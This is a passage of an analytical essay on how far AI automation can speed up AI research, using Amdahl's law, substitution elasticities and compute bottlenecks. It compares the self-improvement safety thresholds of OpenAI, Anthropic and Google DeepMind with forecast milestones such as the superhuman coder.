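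Statistical agencies deal with the same problem by updating the basket from time to time and measuring both versions for an overlapping period. Anthropic could sample a new month of work each year and rate the old and new baskets together. If AI led 40% of the old basket and 30% of the new one in the same month, the ten-point gap would come from changes in the work, because the AI systems would be the same.

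## What automating part of the list does to the pace of research

In the invented 40-hour week, AI led 55% of the researcher's hours. Even if AI did that work ten times as fast as the researcher used to, the whole week's work would still take about half as long as before, because the other 45% would take the same time.

### From a share to a speed-up

Suppose a project takes one unit of time, and AI makes a fraction *f* of it *s* times as fast. The untouched part still takes 1 − *f*, and the rest now takes *f*/*s*. Dividing the old time by the new time gives the overall speed-up:

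$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

With *f* = 0.55 and *s* = 10, the speed-up is 1 / (0.45 + 0.055), or about 1.98. The researcher's 22 hours of building and running shrink to 2.2, the other 18 hours don't change, and the week's work takes 20.2 hours. If AI did its share instantly, the speed-up would be 1 / 0.45, or about 2.22.

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that extra processors do little to speed up the parts of a program that must run one step at a time. After the tenfold speed-up, the untouched tasks take 18 of the 20.2 hours, or 89%. Making the building and running another ten times as fast would save about two more hours, while halving the time for the untouched tasks would save nine.

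The fraction *f* has to be the share of time the automated work took before AI arrived. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that Anthropic weights the 378 categories in its index by the staff time spent on each, so the 26% of work at AL4 would be a share of time. If AI does that work ten times as fast as people did and helps with nothing else, the formula gives a speed-up of 1 / (0.74 + 0.026), or about 1.3.

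But Anthropic sampled the tasks in July 2026, when Claude was already doing much of the work. If the weights also date from then, the 26% is what remains after the speed-up, and that work would once have taken ten times as long. The old total would have been 0.74 + 2.6 = 3.34, so research would now be 3.3 times as fast as before. The published share is consistent with either figure.

### Where the formula breaks down

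Adding up the times makes sense only if the tasks are done one after another. Suppose one person does the 18 hours of deciding, designing, analysing and communicating while a colleague does the 22 hours of building and running for the previous project. They finish a project every 22 hours, because the colleague's share takes longer. If the colleague becomes ten times faster, they finish one every 18 hours, which is only 1.22 times as fast, until they divide the work differently.

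The formula also leaves out work that automation creates. If the researcher has to spend four hours a week checking what the agents did, the week's work takes 24.2 hours and the speed-up falls from 1.98 to 1.65. Toner and colleagues describe a stronger version of this effect, the "expanding pie", in which people keep finding that further progress needs new kinds of work that AI can't yet do. Research might then go very fast with people still central to it.

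The remaining assumption, that every project needs its tasks in fixed proportions, can make the formula underestimate how much automation speeds up research. When building takes almost no time or effort, a team may do much more of it. It could test twenty variants of an idea instead of guessing which three are best, and the extra tests would make up for some of the judgement it lacks.

### Substitutes and complements

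Economists describe this kind of trade-off with a constant-elasticity production function. In Tadepalli's version, research output *R* depends on the amount *r*(*i*) of each task *i*:

$$R = \left( \int_0^1 r(i)^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\, di \right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution. If building becomes 1% cheaper relative to judging, a company that wants the most output for its money does about σ% more building for each unit of judging. Tasks are substitutes when σ is above 1, and enough of one can make up for a shortage of another. They are complements when σ is below 1, and the scarce task eventually limits output however much of the others is done. At σ = 0 the proportions are fixed, which is Amdahl's case.

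If people divide their time optimally between the tasks, the speed-up becomes [(1 − *f*) + *f* *s*^(σ−1)]^(1/(σ−1)). The table shows this speed-up for the same 55%.

| σ | AI does its 55% ten times as fast | AI does its 55% instantly |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 1.98 | 2.22 |
| 0.61 (complements) | 2.75 | 7.7 |
| 1 (borderline) | 3.55 | No limit |
| 2 (substitutes) | 5.95 | No limit |

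Tadepalli uses a baseline σ of 0.61 and allows values from 0 to 0.83. At 0.83, the limit in the last column would be about 110. Two forecasters could therefore agree that AI does 55% of the work and still differ fiftyfold on that limit. The choice of σ matters much less for a tenfold speed-up, which is closer to what companies might see soon.

Nobody seems to have measured σ for the tasks of AI research. The 0.61 comes from *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how automation would affect the whole economy, which represents the complementarity of human and AI labour as a single constant. Its developers call this quite simplified. Similar growth models use values between 0.5 and 0.67, which, according to Tadepalli, draw on estimates of how well machines and buildings substitute for workers in general. These values probably don't describe how well running extra ablations substitutes for choosing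 a good one.

### When one bad step spoils the result

The functions above model amounts of work, but a project can also fail because one step was done badly. The economist Michael Kremer modelled this in 1993 by multiplying together the quality of each task. He named the model after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*.

Suppose nine of an experiment's ten steps each succeed with probability 0.99, and the tenth with probability 0.5. The experiment succeeds with probability 0.99⁹ × 0.5, or about 0.46. Perfecting the nine good steps would raise this only to 0.5, whereas improving the weak one from 0.5 to 0.6 would raise it to about 0.55.

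*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) adds a worker with a fixed amount of time. When a machine takes over some tasks, the worker has more time for the others and does them better, so automating one task changes how much a company gains from automating the next. In the example, AI might take over the nine good steps, and a researcher who concentrates on the tenth might raise its quality from 0.5 to 0.8. If AI matches the old quality of 0.99 on each of its steps, the experiment succeeds 73% of the time. If AI manages only 0.9 on each, the success rate is 31%, which is lower than before the automation.

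Gans and Goldfarb conclude that when tasks depend on each other like this, their average exposure to automation is misleading, and the structure of the bottlenecks matters more. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) argues that the order of the tasks matters too. If AI can do three steps in a row, a person may need to check only the last one, but if a human step follows each of them, someone has to take over three times.

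Research is more forgiving than a rocket launch because a team can usually repeat a failed step. Three independent attempts at the weak step would succeed at least once 87.5% of the time, which would raise the experiment's chance of success to about 80% if someone can tell which attempt worked. A team can see when a program crashes and easily rerun it until it finishes, but a misguided choice of experiment produces no such visible failure, so the O-ring model fits that choice better.

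### Computing power as a missing input

Epoch AI's list includes allocating computing power and keeping clusters running, but no task on it produces more GPUs. Suppose a team writes 50 experiments a week and its share of the cluster can run 60. If AI makes the writing ten times as fast, the team can write 500 experiments a week but still run only 60, which is 20% more than before.

To gain more than that, it would have to choose the 60 experiments better, make each one smaller, or write code that uses the GPUs more efficiently. Writing more efficient code is ordinary engineering, so faster coding loosens the limit somewhat. How much it helps depends on whether computing power and research labour are substitutes or complements.

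Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ, the elasticity of substitution between computing power and researchers, using 2014–2024 data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that period, so the amount the companies bought per employee gives some indication of σ. Their first estimate was 2.58, which would make computing power and researchers strong substitutes.

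They then counted near-frontier experiments instead of raw computing power. If a company's research cluster grows tenfold but its largest model also needs ten times as much computing power to train, the company can run no more full-scale experiments than before. With this measure, the estimate was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

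Whitfill and Wu don't claim to know which version is right. They had only 27 observations, and they assumed that every company in every year used a third as much computing power for research as for training. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a very different estimate for OpenAI in 2024, in which final training runs took only 10% of research and development computing and experiments took the rest. The two figures may be based on different definitions of training. If the true ratio was constant, getting its size wrong wouldn't affect the estimates of σ, but if it changed over the years, both estimates could be wrong.

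A better but more expensive test would be to randomly give some teams more staff and others more computing power. Cunningham and colleagues suggest the cheaper option of asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

Agents also need computing power. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. GPUs that run agents can't run experiments at the same time, so beyond some point, adding agents slows the experiments that test their ideas.

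### Faster execution or a new bottleneck

In *AIs being bad at AI research says nothing about acceleration*, Paleka argues that companies can speed up research a great deal without building an AI scientist, by shortening the feedback loop, the time between a researcher's idea and its result. If each result takes a week, a series of ten experiments that each build on the last takes ten weeks. If agents write the code, start the run and report problems, and the loop shrinks to a day, the same series takes two working weeks. This speedup doesn't require the researcher's judgement to improve, and the agents need hardly any judgement.

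Anthropic similarly argues that ideas on the scale of the Transformer, the design behind current language models, arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. It puts setting the direction at a single-digit percentage of the work. If that is also its share of the time, and AI could speed up all the rest, the limit on the overall speedup under Amdahl's law would be at least 1 / 0.09, or about 11 times. The limit was 2.22 times in the invented week, where people still do 45% of the work.

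Some recent evidence supports Paleka's expectation that execution alone is worth a lot. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that AI can handle software tasks about 20 times as long as those in METR's tests when the results are easy to check, compared with an earlier expectation of about four times. It raises its forecast of AI progress this year as a result. However, it estimates a length below METR's for randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies, so the gain is concentrated in work that is easy to check.

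Anthropic's own figures show how much of a speed-up in coding might carry over to research. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic calls this figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

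In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI, counting only projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question. A METR survey of technical workers, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times.

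The restriction to projects people would have done anyway matters. In April, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of 1,000, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work. But Anthropic lists this among the jobs that nobody would otherwise have done, so it didn't save the company four years of staff time.

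The reply to Paleka is that review, judgement and computing power soon become bottlenecks, and Anthropic reports that human code review has already become one. An engineer who spent four hours a week reading colleagues' code in 2024 would need 32 hours to read eight times as much at the same pace. Anthropic's staff also come up with far more ideas, tools and simulations than the company can pursue, so there is more to choose between.

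AI can take over some of the review. Anthropic has Claude review every proposed change, and found that this would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. That is a good result, because human engineers had missed all of these bugs, but about two-thirds would still have got through.

Anthropic's case for incremental progress also partly supports the reply. In it, Anthropic says that progress in large-scale research depends mostly on tools and resources, which determine how many experiments a company can run and how fast. If so, a company that removes the delays caused by people will still have to wait for its computing cluster to run the experiments.

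Paleka seems right about moderate gains. To double the pace of research, AI has to take over work that fills only a little more than half of the time, and several kinds of engineering could plausibly add up to that. A tenfold gain is a much stronger claim because, if tasks stay in fixed proportions, everything that AI doesn't speed up, including review, choosing experiments and waiting for runs, would have to fit into less than a tenth of the original time.

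### Whether the speed-up feeds on itself

A laboratory that doubles its pace once and stays there is faster, but its progress isn't accelerating. People who expect an intelligence explosion think that *f*, the automated share of the work, will keep rising because faster research soon produces AI that can do the remaining tasks. Under Amdahl's law, raising *f* from 0.9 to 0.99 raises the maximum speedup from tenfold to a hundredfold. New ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so research accelerates only if the gains from automation more than offset that difficulty.

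Cunningham and colleagues ask when progress would keep accelerating without any growth in staff, computing power or other outside inputs. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Their condition is that the product of these quantities exceeds 1:

- The return to research, which is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. (Algorithmic efficiency is how little computing power it takes to train a model of a given ability.) Both have roughly tripled each year, so the ratio is about 1.
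- The proportional gain in research effort from one more point on the index, which nobody has measured directly.
- The gain in capability from greater algorithmic efficiency, which they put at about 6.5. On this estimate, a tenfold improvement in efficiency adds about 15 points to the index.

Each point on the index must therefore raise research productivity by more than 1 / 6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI's benefit to engineers was hard to distinguish from zero. If the fourfold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported is the gain over those 16 points, each point raised productivity by about 9%. That is below the threshold, so Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI progress was probably not yet sustaining its own acceleration.

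The calculation is very rough. Staff reported the uplift for Mythos Preview, not for Opus 4.8, and estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely. Cunningham and colleagues cite, but don't use, an estimate of 10 times a year. With that figure, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to 7%, so 9% would be enough.

Another correction greatly lowers the estimate, because the fourfold uplift applies only to people's work and research also needs computing power. If labour accounts for a third of research inputs and σ is 1, a fourfold gain in labour multiplies research effort by only 4^(1/3), or 1.6. That is 3% per point, which is too low to meet either threshold.

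These figures are averages over more than a year, and the gain from each new model is probably growing. In a July 2026 note for METR, Cunningham and Whitfill, who is also a co-author, call the calibration "very loose". They find no overwhelming evidence for any particular bottleneck, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Automation could also speed up research only briefly. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples and starts with the low-hanging fruit. Some kinds of improvement also have a limit. If a GPU program already runs at half the speed the hardware allows, an agent can at most double its speed.

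Six weeks after the September version of Cunningham and colleagues' paper, Tadepalli reached a more balanced conclusion by separating the share of tasks that are automated from how efficiently AI does them. With a fixed number of chips, automating more tasks spreads the same AI labour more thinly. If a company's chips supply as much research labour as its staff, automating the first half of the tasks can double its research capacity, but automating the rest adds nothing until AI becomes more efficient.

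In simulations that varied the uncertain inputs, a self-sustaining explosion occurred in 49% of cases. Tadepalli warns against reading this as a probability. The model leaves out shortages of computing power for experiments, and it uses the lengths of METR's 96 test tasks, which are tidier than real research, to estimate how fast AI takes over the work. In 80% of the simulations, efficiency was a tighter constraint than the share of tasks AI could do. Knowing the rate of efficiency progress exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, while knowing all the other inputs, including those that determine how fast the automated share grows, would remove 24%.

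## How milestones for automated engineers and automated scientists divide the tasks

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each promised stronger safety measures once AI has automated enough of their research, so they have had to define how much is enough. Forecasters also need definitions, because a predicted date is of little use unless people can tell when AI has reached the milestone. Some definitions name a job that AI could do, some name a group of tasks, and some state only how much faster AI would have to improve.

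### OpenAI's engineer and scientist

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, 15 April 2025) sets out the safeguards the company requires for dangerous models. It has two thresholds for AI self-improvement. A model reaches the "High" threshold when its impact is "equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. OpenAI must then protect the model with stronger security controls.

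"Critical" means fully automated AI research and development, and OpenAI gives two ways to recognise it. The leading indicator is "a superhuman research-scientist agent", which could exist before anyone saw its effect on progress. The lagging indicator is a model that produces a generational improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 to its o3, in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example of the shorter time, which implies about twenty weeks in 2024. At this level, OpenAI would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

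OpenAI uses an engineer to define its lower threshold, High, and a scientist to define the higher one, but it doesn't list the tasks of either. An AI system reaches High if it helps researchers as much as giving each of them an engineer as an assistant would. The system could do everything such an assistant does, or it could do one task, such as debugging, so well that the researchers gain just as much. In the second case, it would reach High without being able to do most of an engineer's job.

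OpenAI equates Critical with full automation, yet the speed test lets people keep some of the work. Under Amdahl's law, a fivefold speed-up is possible as long as the tasks people still do took no more than a fifth of the original time. The other test, a "superhuman research-scientist", is vague. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that AI already has narrow superhuman abilities, so OpenAI should say what more the phrase requires. It also points out that in the system card for GPT-5.5, the safety document OpenAI published with that 2026 model, self-improvement was the only tracked category without outside evaluators. Without them, OpenAI alone decides how to interpret the phrase.

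These definitions may not last. In May, OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach, but by August the company was planning to change it, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) calls the change a rewrite. On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed that laboratories agree on shared thresholds based on perplexity, used alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, so such thresholds would not refer to engineers, scientists or their tasks.

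### Anthropic's move from a job to a pace

Anthropic has already made a similar change to its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from AI (Anthropic, 2026). Version 2.1, from 31 March 2025, had two thresholds for AI research. The lower one, AI R&D-4, was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. The higher one was the ability to dramatically accelerate "effective scaling", which combines growth in computing power with better algorithms.

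In February 2026, Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed AI R&D-4, but said that ruling this out was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later it published version 3.0, a complete rewrite. The new measure was whether AI could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". This could mean doubling either AI progress or researchers' productivity, and in April version 3.1 specified that it meant AI progress.

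Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, took effect on 8 July and gives two ways to meet the threshold. The first is that Anthropic's models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at no more than five times the cost. Because this criterion covers both jobs, Anthropic doesn't have to draw a line between them, which helps because its engineers do research and its researchers do engineering. The criterion leaves out people in other jobs, including executives who decide how much computing power each team gets.

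The second is a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress. Anthropic must observe or expect progress in overall AI capabilities at twice the rate it would see without significant help from AI. That rate must also be double the fastest it has seen over at least three generations of models without such help. It must also be plausible that automated research or engineering, rather than extra staff or computing power, accounts for much of the doubling, so that the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

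Doubling the overall pace of AI progress through better algorithms alone requires more than doubling the pace of algorithmic progress. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a combined gain of 9 times. Two such years in one would mean a gain of 9 × 9 = 81 times. If computing power still only triples, the algorithms have to supply the remaining 81 / 3 = 27, which is 3 × 3 × 3, or three years of algorithmic progress in one.

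Anthropic has since announced that it meets the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a company filing of 10 November that bases the decision on "what we expect from future models" and on Anthropic's overall rate of progress. In a system card dated one day earlier, Anthropic said that Claude Mythos 5.2, then its newest released model, did not meet the threshold, but called that assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that the two statements are compatible because the system card assesses only Mythos 5.2, while the filing reflects Anthropic's expectations for later research.

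According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving*, METR found that month that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. That is close to the new threshold, but it doesn't show which tasks AI had taken over. Anthropic could meet its old threshold only with a system that did a particular job, but it can meet the new one while people still do part of every job.

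UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* relays a TechCrunch report that Anthropic was considering another policy update, meant to keep people in control of how it develops its models.

### The staff survey and METR's review

Anthropic surveyed 16 employees on whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher. According to the model's system card, none thought it could become a drop-in replacement within three months, even with better tools and scaffolding. Survey results also supported part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, which argued that Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field.

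In May, METR published a review of that part of the report and concluded that the survey results provided little evidence about the overall risk. The sample was small, the questions were not detailed enough, and Anthropic's framing could have influenced the answers. METR also cited its earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys.

The sample was also small. Even if the 16 employees had been chosen at random, a result of 0 out of 16 would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with up to 21% of staff thinking the model could replace an entry-level researcher. METR also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Removing that answer raises the upper limit only to 22%, so the mistake barely affects the result, but it lowers confidence in how carefully Anthropic handled the data.

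The lack of detail is a bigger problem for a task inventory. Employees who are asked whether AI can replace a colleague have to combine their judgments about coding, running experiments, interpreting them and working with others into a single answer. An honest answer would be "no" both for a model that could do everything except notice a suspicious result and for one that could only fix typos. METR recommended more finely graded answer options, a larger sample and different framing. A survey could go further and ask about each task on Epoch AI's list separately.

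METR's most important objection is probably that Anthropic's argument left out a substantial acceleration before full automation. If AI took over three-quarters of every researcher's work, measured by time, and did it almost instantly, research could go up to four times as fast, even though AI couldn't replace any employee. A survey only about replacement would miss this speedup. Anthropic's current threshold is better in this respect because its second test doesn't require AI to replace anyone.

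METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied on evidence beyond the original report, including its own evaluations and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field. It would probably have disagreed based on the original report's evidence alone. It also recommended that Anthropic publish more leading indicators.

### Google DeepMind's two levels

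Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework serves much the same purpose as the policies of OpenAI and Anthropic. The September 2025 version sets separate levels for acceleration and automation. A model reaches the acceleration level if people have used it to speed up AI development and if AI progress has become substantially faster than its historical rate. It reaches the automation level if it can fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google that focuses on improving AI, at roughly comparable total cost.

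The acceleration level has become vaguer. In the first version, from May 2024, Google DeepMind gave a threefold increase in the pace of algorithmic progress as an example, but the later version has no figure. Google DeepMind published three versions in sixteen months, so the wording may well have changed again since.

The word "any" makes the automation threshold ambiguous. If a model must be able to replace whichever team one picks, it has to do the work of Google's best research groups, including choosing their projects. If replacing one team is enough, a model might qualify by taking over a group that makes GPU kernels faster, whose targets are set outside the group. The first reading seems more natural for a threshold about severe risk. Under both readings the threshold applies to teams, so it probably doesn't cover the people who divide computing power between them.

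### The coders and researchers in forecasts

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, has a milestone called the superhuman coder. Leaving aside speed and cost, this is an AI system that can do the job of the best human coder on the tasks involved in AI research. In the accompanying forecast, coding includes implementing experiments but not coming up with ideas or setting priorities. The system must also be able to code in every researcher's area of expertise, so it can't specialise in one area such as data pipelines.

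The scenario's superhuman AI researcher has to meet the same standard on all cognitive tasks in AI research. "Cognitive" excludes physical work such as replacing a GPU, but it covers every task on Epoch AI's list that a person could do from a keyboard. This milestone therefore adds nearly all of the scientist's work to the earlier one, along with any of the engineer's work that isn't coding.

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, replaced the superhuman coder with the automated coder in a new forecasting model. An automated coder can do all the coding work of a company trying to build very advanced AI and replace its entire coding staff. It must be at least as productive without human coders as human coders are without AI. The tasks look much the same, but the new definition refers to a group of employees. Coders also notice problems, remember why someone wrote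 a strange piece of code and answer colleagues' questions, and a company that dismissed them would need another way to get this work done.

Epoch AI notes that *AI 2027* extrapolated METR's time horizon to predict when its superhuman coder would arrive. METR's test tasks are tidier than the real job, so they suit a milestone defined in terms of coding tasks somewhat better than one defined in terms of staff.

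### OpenAI's intern and automated researcher

OpenAI also has two public goals separate from its safety thresholds. In autumn 2025, as The Information reported, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki predicted that AI systems would be able to do intern-level research by September 2026 and more advanced AI research by March 2028.

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that by its own measurements it had reached the first goal. It defines a research intern as a system that can "carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition does not specify a success rate. OpenAI's agents needed at least one human intervention in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks in which they succeeded, so they might not have met a stricter definition.

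"Intern" is also a slightly misleading name for OpenAI's system. A human intern often gets a vague problem and has to work out what the supervisor wants, whereas the system only has to handle tasks that somebody has already defined well. But if a task takes a skilled researcher several days, few interns could finish it as quickly.

The second goal is less clearly defined. In the same announcement, OpenAI describes an automated AI researcher that can "work under human supervision" to advance deep learning and alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend. Press accounts described a more independent system. Harvey (2025), in *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*, wrote that it would handle entire research projects autonomously, and Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, wrote that it would set its own research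 questions. OpenAI may well intend the system to choose its own questions, but the company's published description would also fit one that pursued questions chosen by people.

### The milestones against the six categories

The table compares the milestones with Epoch AI's categories. "Included" means that a system would need to do most of the work in that category. Many entries are inferences from a job title or a short definition. The pace thresholds have the same entry in every category because they don't specify any tasks.

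| Milestone | Decide | Design | Build | Run | Analyze | Communicate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High (April 2025) | Excluded | Unclear | Included | Included | Unclear | Unclear |
| OpenAI, Critical, scientist agent (April 2025) | Included | Included | Included | Included | Included | Unclear |
| Anthropic, entry-level researcher (March 2025, since replaced) | Excluded | Unclear | Included | Included | Included | Included |
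| Anthropic, all scientists and engineers (July 2026) | Included | Included | Included | Included | Included | Unclear |
| Google DeepMind, automation (September 2025) | Unclear | Included | Included | Included | Included | Unclear |
| Superhuman coder (April 2025) | Excluded | Unclear | Included | Unclear | Unclear | Excluded |
| Automated coder (December 2025) | Excluded | Unclear | Included | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
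| Superhuman AI researcher (April 2025) | Included | Included | Included | Included | Included | Unclear |
| OpenAI, research intern (September 2026) | Excluded | Unclear | Included | Included | Unclear | Unclear |
| OpenAI, automated AI researcher (September 2026) | Unclear | Included | Included | Included | Included | Unclear |
| Pace thresholds of all three companies | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

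Every milestone that names a job or a type of work includes Build. Five of them exclude Decide, and people usually mean these five when they talk about automating the engineer or the junior researcher. The categories between Build and Decide cause most of the difficulty.

*AI 2027* separates having an idea from implementing it, but experiment design involves decisions that fall between the two. In Hugging Face's attention test, someone told to try grouped-query attention still had to choose the size of the model, how long to train it and how much loss of quality to accept. Training on too little text could have hidden a real difference. A good mid-career engineer would often settle these details, so OpenAI's High threshold probably includes some experiment design. A research intern, in OpenAI's sense, could receive a plan with all these details already settled.

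Coders also have to interpret results to some extent, because they need to know whether their code works. The repeated random seed in SmolLM3, for example, caused a disappointing score but no error message. An AI could arguably qualify as a superhuman coder if it fixed such a bug quickly once someone suspected it, because there was no coding task until then. To qualify as an automated coder, it would probably have to suspect the bug itself. If the company had relied on human coders to notice such bugs and then dismissed those coders, there might be nobody else who would notice.

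Monitoring a run involves little coding, though engineers usually do it. An automated coder must do it only if the people who watch the runs count as "coding staff". The answer may not change the forecast date much, because agents already monitor runs fairly well. But deciding whether to abandon a run is riskier, since a mistake can waste months of computing. A definition that includes "monitoring" should specify whether it covers that decision.

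At the highest level, executives allocate computing power, rather than research engineers or scientists. Anthropic's models could therefore replace all its scientists and engineers while executives continued to divide up the cluster. A superhuman AI researcher, in contrast, has to be good enough to allocate computing power itself, because this is a cognitive task in AI research. OpenAI's automated researcher works under supervision, so people might keep the decision even if the system could make it better. Two forecasters could agree about a system's abilities but disagree about whether it had reached the milestone, if only one of them thinks the milestone requires permission to make such decisions as well as the ability.

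An AI system that replaces one entry-level researcher has to coordinate with a human team. It must understand half-finished messages, ask the right person for help and explain its results to busy colleagues. A system that replaces the whole team can skip most of this and share information in whatever form works best. In this respect, Anthropic's old threshold demands more than its current one, although the old one was supposedly easier. A company could conceivably automate a whole research group before it could convincingly replace any one member, so the milestones don't have a fixed order.

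### A system that can't choose what to try

A hypothetical system that does everything in the Build and Run categories without help illustrates the differences. If a researcher asks it to compare two kinds of attention, it writes the code, prepares the data, trains both models, fixes any faults and returns the scores. It can't suggest which kinds of attention are worth comparing, so people do that and all the other work.

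The system is clearly a research intern by OpenAI's definition. It probably also reaches OpenAI's High threshold, because it does most of what a researcher would ask of an assistant engineer. If speed and cost are ignored, it is also a superhuman coder and an automated coder, though an automated coder must notice when its own code gives wrong results. It might have passed Anthropic's old test for an entry-level researcher, since other people choose the problems for someone in that job, but an entry-level researcher must also interpret and explain results.

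The system is not a superhuman research scientist or a superhuman AI researcher, and it can't replace all of Anthropic's scientists. It doesn't meet Google DeepMind's automation level if that level requires automating every team, but it could if automating one team with fixed targets is enough. OpenAI's own description of an automated AI researcher leaves it unclear whether the system would qualify. It wouldn't qualify under Kahn's description, because it can't set its own research questions.

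Whether automation reaches the pace thresholds depends on how much time people's remaining work takes. In the invented 40-hour week from earlier, automating all the building and running could speed up research by at most 2.22 times, far below the fivefold increase in OpenAI's Critical threshold.

It would probably also fail Anthropic's test, which requires total progress to speed up by a factor of 2. In Anthropic's example, algorithmic progress and growth in computing power each normally contribute half of the year's progress. If algorithmic progress sped up as much as research, by a factor of 2.22, and computing power kept growing at its usual rate, total progress would speed up by a factor of (1 + 2.22) / 2, or about 1.6.

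If the system also took over analysis, communication and half of the design work, people would keep only the 4 hours of deciding and 3 hours of design, so the limit would rise to 40 / 7, or 5.7 times. With the same assumptions, total progress would be about 3.4 times as fast as normal. This improved system could pass the pace tests of both OpenAI and Anthropic, though a shortage of computing power for experiments or the need for people to check its work could easily keep it from passing. The example shows that a company could reach a threshold for "fully automated" research, as OpenAI defines it, while people still choose what to try, which many consider the core of a scientist's job.

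### Why a job may seem harder than its tasks

People may give two milestones different dates even when both cover the same tasks, if only one of them names a job. The best evidence comes from AI Impacts, a research organisation that has repeatedly surveyed AI researchers about the future. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 survey, which had 2,778 respondents.

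Some respondents estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others estimated when machines would be able to carry out every occupation better and more cheaply. Both groups were asked when this would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it. The table shows when the combined forecasts reached a 50% chance in this survey and the previous one.

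| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The respondents expected machines to be able to do every occupation decades after they can do every task. If an occupation is just a bundle of tasks, the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks, and it could be earlier, since some tasks may not be part of any job. The respondents evidently didn't treat a job as the sum of its tasks, at least when they answered these questions.

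One explanation is that respondents thought a job contains something that a list of tasks leaves out, such as Paleka's "dark matter", or the responsibility for making the parts fit together. Another is that "every task" made them think of the short, well-defined tasks that people give to AI, while "every occupation" made them think of surgeons, judges and chief executives. The survey may have encouraged this, because before answering about all occupations, respondents considered four specific ones, including AI researcher, and then named one that they expected to be among the last taken over by machines.

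Different people answered the two questions, so the gap doesn't show that anyone contradicted themselves. The gap is also for the whole economy, where laws and customers' preferences may have influenced the answers despite the instructions. Those factors matter much less inside an AI company, so the gap for AI research alone could be far smaller.

Still, the same effect could influence forecasts of automated AI research. The superhuman coder milestone is defined by performing coding tasks, and the automated coder milestone by replacing a coding staff. A forecaster might well give the second a later date even if they expected AI to master the same skills at the same time. A simple test would be to give a group of forecasters one list of tasks, then ask a random half when AI will be able to do everything on it and the other half when AI will be able to replace the people who do those tasks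 now.

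## Whether engineering is automated before research judgement

Forecasts of automated AI research usually put the engineer before the scientist, as *AI 2027* does with its superhuman coder and superhuman AI researcher. The argument for this order has four premises:

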